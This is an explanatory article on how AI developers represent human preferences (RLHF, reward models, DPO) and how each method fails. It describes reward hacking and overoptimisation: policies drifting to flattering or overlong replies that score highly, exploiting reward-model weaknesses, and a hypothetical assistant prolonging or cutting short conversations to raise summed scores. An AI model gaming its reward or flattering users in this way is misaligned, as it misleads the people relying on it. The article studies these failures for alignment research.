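# Methods for representing human preferences in AI alignment, and how each one fails

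## What does it mean to represent human preferences, and where can it go wrong?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Developers train a modern system rather than programming each of its responses. They repeatedly adjust a large neural network so that its output does better on some measure, which therefore has to stand for what people want. Representing human preferences means deciding what to record about people, such as their comparisons, choices, or written rules, and turning that record into something developers can use in training.

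Developers wouldn't need to represent human preferences if they could write down good behaviour as a formula. This works for chess, because the rules determine who has won, but nobody knows how to do it for most tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and there is no known way to define "clean" in terms of pixels and joint angles. A rough formula might award one point for each object no longer on the table, but a robot could then get full marks by sweeping the crockery onto the floor.

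Answers in ordinary language are even harder to score automatically. A program can count words and check spelling, but these checks reveal little about whether advice is sound. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a forerunner of ChatGPT, says the company used human judgements because the problems are complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics miss part of them. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not define or write themselves, so developers use those judgements to build a proxy for human preferences.

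The true reward is the quantity developers care about, and the proxy reward is the score that training raises in its place. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy as misspecified if it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering, meaning that it scores some answer lower than a worse one. Nobody can apply this criterion directly, because nobody observes the true reward.

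### Preference, utility and reward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as someone preferring X to Y. A preference belongs to a person or group, so it differs from the claim that X is simply better than Y. It also compares two items, so "this answer is good" does not express one.

A utility function u represents a person's preferences by giving each option a number, so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. Such a function can exist only if the preferences are complete (of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (whoever ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z). The numbers show only the order of the options, so 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 represent the same preferences. To measure the strength of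 preferences, decision theorists use gambles. They assign the best option a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If someone is indifferent between getting the middle option for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middle option has a utility of 0.7.

Assigning one number to each option does not always capture a person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A person may not prefer either option to the other and still not be indifferent between them.

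Engineers use "reward" to mean the number that a training procedure assigns to what a system does. In the classic set-up, the system acts in steps, each step earns a reward, and the value of the whole sequence is the sum of the rewards. Chatbots usually receive one reward for a complete answer. A utility function describes a person, whereas a reward is used to change a machine. Researchers connect the two by assuming that people compare things as if some reward function lay behind their comparisons. They often blur the difference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that the field uses "reward" for desires, goals, intentions and biological signals alike.

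### What people say, what they choose, what is good for them

Evidence about preferences comes mainly from what people say and what they choose, and both can mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and she takes nothing out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Anyone who inferred her tastes from the first choice alone would wrongly conclude that she does not care for apples. Asking her might have worked better, although people also give polite answers. Questions can also reveal preferences that no choice can, such as which lottery ticket she hopes will win.

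Neither form of evidence settles what is good for a person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a click on a link may neither benefit the person nor reflect their values. Philosophers equate welfare with material conditions, the satisfaction of wishes, or a state of mind such as happiness, and only the second view defines welfare in terms of preferences. People also have preferences unrelated to their own welfare, such as wanting to keep up a tradition or to give money away because they think justice requires it.

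A designer thus has several possible targets. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists six: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and well informed, their interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do according to the person or their society. Designers currently rely heavily on what people choose or say they prefer, and hope that this is close enough to the other targets.

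### One request, from interest to outcome

Suppose a baker has written a plan for her own shop and asks an AI assistant whether the plan is ready to take to the bank. Her *interest*, or the part that matters here, is to avoid putting her savings into a shop that can't earn enough to pay its rent.

The assistant produces two replies. One praises the plan and corrects only a few points of wording. The other warns that the shop would lose money every month even if it met the plan's own sales forecast. The baker picks the reply she likes better, and that choice is her *judgement*. In many projects, a paid labeller compares the replies instead of the user. OpenAI chose the labellers for its 2022 models with a screening test and gave them written instructions. It acknowledged that the resulting models reflected the preferences of those labellers and its own researchers, which might not match those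 of any wider group.

The *recorded data* contains only the request, the two replies and which one the rater preferred, not how strongly she preferred it or why.

Developers use many such records to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single score to predict which answers people prefer. The standard approach, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Developers use these scores for training, for ranking and filtering answers, and for automated evaluation (*Preference learning in shades of gray*, 2026).

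The *policy* is the AI system being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a request. Training raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole procedure of training a reward model on human judgements and then using it to train the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter method that trains the policy on human comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model.

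The *outcome* is what happens to the next baker who asks. She reads the reply, decides whether to go to the bank, and two years later has a shop or a debt. The basic procedure doesn't add any of this to the data. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models learn human approval, and people can approve of things that do them no good.

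### How hard training pushes on the score

The gap between score and benefit matters more the further training goes to raise the score. The reference policy is the system before preference training. Its answers are mostly sensible, and developers usually fit the reward model to similar answers, so scores are most trustworthy for answers like these. RLHF therefore normally includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the standard arrangement, in which the reward model supplies the score and the reference policy supplies the penalty.

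The distance in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer drawn from the trained policy, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many draws. Two identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gave 2% of the time, that answer has become 50 times more likely, and the divergence is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9 nats. The penalty weight, β, sets how much each nat lowers the score, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began.

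A system can also optimise for the reward model's score without further training. In best-of-n sampling, it generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place. For best-of-n, this equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, provided that no two answers tie. Four answers give about 0.6 nats and sixty-four give about 3.2. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats, so the method optimises only mildly unless n is enormous.

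Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops measuring well. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses an example with invented numbers to show how this can happen even to a fairly good measure. The example has three possible answers, which in the baker's case could be a candid reply, a vague one and a gushing one. The reference policy gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature on which the gushing reply happens to excel. The resulting scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the lowest-quality reply gets the highest reward.

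Between the two common answers the proxy is a sound guide, since the candid reply beats the vague one on score and on quality. The highest score of all, though, goes to the worst answer. Best-of-n sampling on these figures gives the following averages:

| Drafts (n) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Selecting the highest-scoring reply from a few drafts helps because it filters out the vague reply. With sixty-four drafts, the gushing reply appears nearly three times in four, and it is selected whenever it appears. The score keeps rising as the number of drafts grows, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

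### Six kinds of failure

The baker's request can go wrong at every stage, and it helps to have separate names for the ways.

*Judgement error* is a mismatch between what people say or do and what benefits them or matters to them. The baker is tired and proud of her plan, so she picks the reply that only praises it and doesn't check the rent against the forecast herself.

*Modelling error* occurs when the formula or the learned model misrepresents the judgements that went into it, which can happen even if every judgement is sound. For example, if people preferred candid replies that were also long, the reward model might learn to give high scores to length. More data of the same sort may not help because, as Casper and colleagues note, many different reward functions can fit the same feedback.

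*Overoptimisation* is a form of Goodhart's law in which training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. The policy drifts towards ten-page replies that score better every week but help the baker less. Overoptimisation usually starts from one of the errors above, but it needs a separate name because a flawed score can be harmless, or even useful, under light optimisation, as it was with four drafts in the table.

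*Aggregation error* occurs when combining the preferences of people who disagree loses or overrides some of those preferences. For example, if six out of ten bakers like blunt criticism and four find it crushing, the error would be a policy that is blunt with all ten. The standard reward model is prone to this by construction because, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes, it produces a single scalar reward from the judgements of many annotators. Disagreement among annotators then looks like noise around one correct answer.

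*Preference change* means that what people want shifts over time, or that the system itself changes it. After a year of cheerful replies, the baker can no longer bear ordinary criticism and marks down any answer that contains it. It is unclear whether the system should then serve her current preferences or the ones she had a year ago. Most methods do not address this question because, according to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), they assume a single objective whose authority stays the same.

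*Wrong target* covers preferences that the data records accurately but that the system should not serve. For example, the baker wants a version of the accounts that hides an old debt from the bank, and she would still want it after careful thought. The policy produces it. This category also includes malicious and self-harming preferences, as well as the modest wishes of people who have adapted to deprivation, a case that *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Some critics argue that preferences are the wrong target in general.

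You can rarely tell from a single bad reply which failure produced it. If the assistant flatters the next baker, the cause may be that earlier users liked flattery, that the reward model confused flattery with friendliness, or that training exaggerated a slight bias in the scores. Better-informed judges address only the first cause, and a larger β mainly addresses the last. Better data or fitting doesn't help with the hidden debt, because every step there worked as its designers intended.

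### The families of method

Methods for representing preferences fall into six broad families, which developers can and do combine:

- **Scores learned from comparisons:** people say which of two answers is better, and training raises the score that best accounts for their verdicts.
- **Hindsight feedback:** people judge an answer once they know its outcome, or have seen a simulation of it.
- **Inference from behaviour:** an algorithm works backwards from what people do to the goals that would make sense of it.
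- **Written principles:** developers state the standard in words, though in reinforcement learning, as *Institutional AI* (2026) points out, the words must still end up as a single number.
- **Rules for combining conflicting views:** a voting rule, a weighting or a set of separate models takes the place of a simple average.
- **Standards set by roles, institutions or public deliberation:** the system answers to what, for instance, a good financial adviser owes a client, whatever this particular client happens to like.

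## How is a score learned from people's comparisons?

RLHF has three steps: collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and training the policy.

The idea is older than chatbots. In an early system called TAMER, people scored a software agent's actions one at a time, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In 2017, Christiano and colleagues got a version working with deep neural networks. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks, and comparisons worked just as well.

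Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT models became the template for later work. OpenAI said it trained the first ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected data.

### Collecting comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produced the reference policy. For each of roughly 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, which gave the team between six and thirty-six pairwise comparisons per prompt.

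The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Other projects report similar figures. *HREF* (2024) found agreement of about 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports 72% on 119 examples, counting it as half an agreement when only one of the two raters called a tie.

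How often people agree depends heavily on which answers they compare. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people agreed 65% of the time when two good systems had written the summaries, and 87% when one system's summaries were much worse. A low agreement rate may therefore result from careless raters, differences in taste, or answers of nearly equal quality.

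### Fitting the scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each answer a score r. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

The second form shows that only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

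Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer reply A to reply B. The gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), or about 1. Now suppose B beats a third reply, C, by the same margin. Gaps add up, so A is 2 points above C, and the formula predicts that 88% of raters will prefer A to C. But if most raters actually prefer C to A, no set of scores can fit all three results.

(The 73% in this example is the split of opinion on one pair. InstructGPT's 73% is the rate at which two raters agree, and they can agree on either answer. If every pair divided raters in the same proportion, 73% agreement would require a split of about 84 to 16.)

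To find the scores, developers minimise a loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the recorded choices. For one comparison it is

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected).

The loss for one comparison is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point lower. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B, the average loss is 0.69 if the model scores A and B equally, 0.58 if it scores A one point higher, and 0.86 if it scores A three points higher. A three-point gap gives a higher loss than no gap because it implies that votes for B are very unlikely, but 27 of the 100 votes were for B.

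In practice, developers rarely have a hundred votes on one pair. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the data are sparse, so the reward model has to generalise to replies, prompts and people that were not in its training data. It can do so because it is a language model with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, so similar answers tend to get similar scores. Without that link between answers, a single vote for A would push the gap between the two scores towards infinity, since the loss would keep shrinking as the gap grew. Ouyang and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they shuffled all the comparisons together and their reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved it by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

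The formula also doesn't account for accidental errors. When two scores differ by 10, it predicts that a rater will pick the worse answer about once in 22,000 tries, but people misclick far more often. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted probability at 95%.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predict the choices of people whose comparisons were not in the training data. They split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out, about as well as another labeller would have done.

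### Training the policy

In the last step, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this step and no new human judgements. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained policy gives to answer y, and π₀(y) for its probability under the reference policy. Training seeks the policy that maximises

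average score − β × KL(π, π₀),

where KL is the KL divergence and β the penalty weight. For any one prompt, the best policy has an exact formula:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The best policy's probabilities are the reference policy's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(score/β) and divided by Z, the number that makes them sum to 1. Call this policy q. For any policy π, the objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(π, q). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals q and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals q.

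If the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often and A scores one point higher, then at β = 0.5 the trained policy gives A exp(1/β), or about 7.4, times as often as B, which is 88% of the time. Always answering A would raise the average score from 0.88 to 1 (counting B as 0), but the larger KL penalty would reduce the total from 0.72 to 0.65. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000, so the policy almost never gives B.

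The starting probabilities matter as well. The last column of this table shows what happens if the reference policy gives A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time.

| Penalty weight β | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

At β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives A exactly as often as raters prefer it. With a smaller β, it turns a majority of 73% into near-unanimity. Whether that is desirable depends on why the other 27% chose B. If they slipped, the policy has cleaned up noise, but if they wanted something different, it has stopped serving them. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score, so preference training can only reweight what the system might already have written. (Halpern and colleagues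 use β for the inverse of this penalty weight, so in their formulas a larger β moves the policy further.)

Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT's training also made it worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of that decline by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training.

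Developers can repeat the last two steps by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and refitting the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The formula for the best policy assumes that the scores are accurate. Researchers have since used scaling laws for overoptimisation to describe how true quality falls as training optimises the policy more strongly for those scores.

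### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. If a set of scores determines a policy, then a policy reveals the scores for which it would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z.

Z is the awkward part, because computing it means summing over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so it cancels:

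r(A) − r(B) = β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)].

DPO puts this gap into the ordinary reward-model loss and adjusts the policy directly. For each comparison, with A the chosen answer and B the rejected one, the loss is

−ln [1 / (1 + exp(−gap))], where gap is the right-hand side above.

Developers need only the probabilities that the two policies give to the two recorded answers, and don't have to generate new answers during training.

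Suppose β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The implied score gap is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14, which predicts that 53% of raters prefer A. If the true figure is 73%, training keeps widening the gap until A's probability has grown relative to B's by a factor of about 22,000, as in the RLHF example. Each comparison has a larger effect on the policy the more wrongly the policy currently orders the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

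*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for standard RLHF. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. This is decent evidence that DPO loses little compared with RLHF on tasks of this size. The results don't test the assumptions behind the scores, because DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry model and has the same objective as RLHF, so any error that comes from that model affects both methods.

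### What labs use now

The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but according to Lambert, no influential model used the method until that autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Variants of DPO then dominated openly published work through 2024.

Preference training is now one stage among several. Lambert's textbook, last revised in November 2026, describes three kinds of training that follow the initial text prediction: imitation of good answers, preference training by RLHF or DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for instance by running code the system wrote. The open model Tülu 3 (2024) was trained on about a million examples to imitate, a million preference pairs and 10,000 checkable problems. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was trained far more heavily on checkable problems, with preference reward models added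 in a final round. Several recent developers train separate specialists and then merge their skills into one model. Kimi K3 combines nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that preference tuning is good at shaping taste but poor at shaping correctness, and that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work. Advice, tone and other matters that no program can check still depend on human judgement or a substitute for it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers rely heavily on RLHF for alignment and some also use DPO, though they disclose little about the process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that companies usually repeat the procedure, updating the preference data and the reward models as they go.

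### What comparisons cannot reveal

The scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between scores, and so the predictions, unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift doesn't change the best policy either, so it does no harm when a chatbot is choosing among replies to one prompt. It does matter if the score is used as a grade. If both replies to the baker are bad, the reward model can learn which is less bad, but it can't learn from the comparison that neither is fit to send. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

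In tasks with many steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step can reverse the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses one point for every step until it reaches its destination, so it should take the shortest route. Adding two points to every step makes each one worth +1, and the agent then does best by never arriving. If people compare clips of equal length, both reward functions predict the same choices.

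Comparisons also give little information about how strongly a person prefers one answer. The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap between two answers' scores from how consistently people choose, not from how much they care. Suppose 99 out of 100 raters prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one. The gap is 4.6. Now suppose one business plan would ruin a baker and another would not, but only 60 of 100 raters prefer the second plan because the rest miss the problem. The gap is 0.4. The reward model would then penalize the spelling mistake over ten times as much as the ruinous plan. Some researchers also ask raters how strong their preference is. Raters in *How Far Can Camels Go?* could mark an answer "clearly better" or "slightly better", but the researchers merged the two when they measured agreement.

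So more consistent raters can provide less information. If people always choose the option with the higher score, their choices reveal only the order of the scores. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent person ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so comparisons of outcomes don't show whether the gamble is worth taking.

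The rankings also leave out the reason for each choice. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers mark whether answers contained made-up facts or harmful advice, but the reward model's loss uses only the rankings. The model can therefore learn the reason only indirectly, from features that the preferred answers share.

The case for representing preferences by a single score rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem requires the preferences to be complete and transitive and to meet two further conditions. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* argues that almost none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on how a question is framed, and mix several qualities that must be reduced to one number. With many raters, a single score also has to combine preferences that conflict. Halpern and colleagues show that, under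 ideal conditions, it combines them much like a voting rule called the Borda count.

### Do people judge by adding up rewards?

When people compare clips of behaviour that last several steps, the formula also needs an assumption about how to score a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues gave each step a reward and used the sum as the clip's score. Knox and colleagues argue that people don't judge clips this way.

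Their example is a pair of short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best that was possible. When actions have predictable results,

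regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total still possible at the end).

Suppose an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both add up to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces summed rewards with negative regret, so it predicts that people will usually choose the first clip. That clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Where luck is involved, regret depends on the decision rather than the result, so buying a lottery ticket is still a mistake if the ticket wins.

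To test this, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They then collected 1,812 preferences between short clips from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Regret fits better, though on this measure both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Both models led to near-optimal driving with large samples, but the regret model did so more often with small ones.

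This evidence comes from one simple game whose rewards the participants had been taught. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best available behaviour. A labeller who cannot read a cash-flow forecast cannot judge how far a reply to the baker falls short of the best one. Even so, the results are evidence against the summed-reward model, because people clearly took account of where a clip began and ended.

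If people do judge by regret, standard methods learn an approximation of an action's *optimal advantage* rather than its reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for anything worse. If developers learned it perfectly and mistakenly used it as a reward, the best behaviour would stay the same. This may explain why the usual method works as well as it does.

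However, if a small error puts the learned number for the best action slightly above zero, an agent that adds these numbers up can gain without limit by going round in circles, so it never finishes. If the error puts the number slightly below zero, every step lowers the total and the agent tries to end the task early, even when it should carry on. Using the number as a reward changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, and in 73 of those the direction of the change matched this explanation. Adding training clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward from that point, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

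Chatbot training mostly avoids the problem because it treats each reply as a complete task and never adds up scores over a conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since rewards are meant to accumulate, but makes sense if it is an advantage. The algorithm is the same either way, but the difference would matter if a developer trained an assistant on whole conversations by adding up the scores of its replies. The assistant would then gain by keeping the baker talking if good replies scored slightly above zero, or by ending the conversation before she had her answer if they scored slightly below.

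## Why does training a system to raise its score go wrong?

In the example of the baker's three replies, quality fell once optimisation found a rare answer that the proxy overrated. The same pattern occurs in real systems. As optimisation increases, training increasingly favours answers that the policy would rarely have written and that the reward model has learned little about.

### How quality rises and then falls

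Researchers had often seen this pattern but had not measured it carefully, because detecting small changes in quality takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human judges. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its score as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

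With both methods the true reward rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly further optimisation undoes the improvement. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is not the penalty weight.) The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using tests with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

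With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives these gains:

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, or 4 nats. Choosing among 60,000 drafts gives about the same quality as choosing among four. If a better reward model lowered b to 0.2, the peak would move to about 1,400 drafts, with a gain of 1.25.

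For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep adding points for length well beyond the range where length helps. They draw this conclusion because random error in the scores cannot explain the fall. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise follow a bell curve. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, V/(V + N) points of quality, where V is the variance of true quality and N is the variance of the noise. This is half a point if the variances are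 equal, and it is always positive, so average quality would keep rising with the score.

Larger reward models had a smaller b. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked in quality at almost the same KL divergence. These experiments exclude judgement error because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

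### How much does more data help?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K).

In this argument, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws beats the average by about σ√(2 ln N). M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the data can support a gain of at most about σ√(2 ln 2M). Similarly, a KL limit of K nats allows roughly the best of e^K answers, for a gain of at most σ√(2K). The lower of these two bounds limits the gain.

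When data is the constraint, the gain is proportional to √(ln M), so doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would add less than 3% to the gain. The law also suggests that the KL limit should grow with ln M, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons that it had labeled. For each proxy, they found the best gain that best-of-n sampling could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. A curve of the form constant + slope × √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with realistic noise, which flipped about a third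 of the labels.

The experiment clearly rules out gains that grow in proportion to M or √M. It provides weaker evidence that they grow with the square root of the logarithm of M, because a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy about as well. The study used no human labels, and it selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one.

The theory puts an upper limit on the gain, but a limit alone doesn't make quality fall. The proxy in the proof gives an average score to any answer it has no data on, so optimising against it never favours an answer merely because it is unfamiliar. Real reward models, however, give confident scores to unfamiliar answers, and some of those scores are far too high.

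### Does DPO escape the problem?

DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven KL penalty weights each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well. When the penalty was weak, most models peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, was less prone to overoptimisation.

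This happens because the DPO loss constrains only the relative probabilities of the two recorded answers. Suppose two bakers compare a candid reply with a vague one and prefer different ones, and the reference policy gives both replies equal probability. The loss is lowest when the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each reply 50% satisfies this, but so does one that gives each 1% and puts the remaining 98% on a reply nobody has rated. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues confirmed that DPO and related methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

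Developers can also run DPO "online", where the current policy writes new pairs of answers and an AI judge chooses between them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tried this on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes, then trained smaller judges on its verdicts and used those to train policies. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's rating by the gold judge rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. An untrained judge of the same size produced a policy that finished higher, at 542. Collecting new answers is therefore not enough to prevent this decline if the judge stays fixed, because the policy's stories move away from those the judge was trained on.

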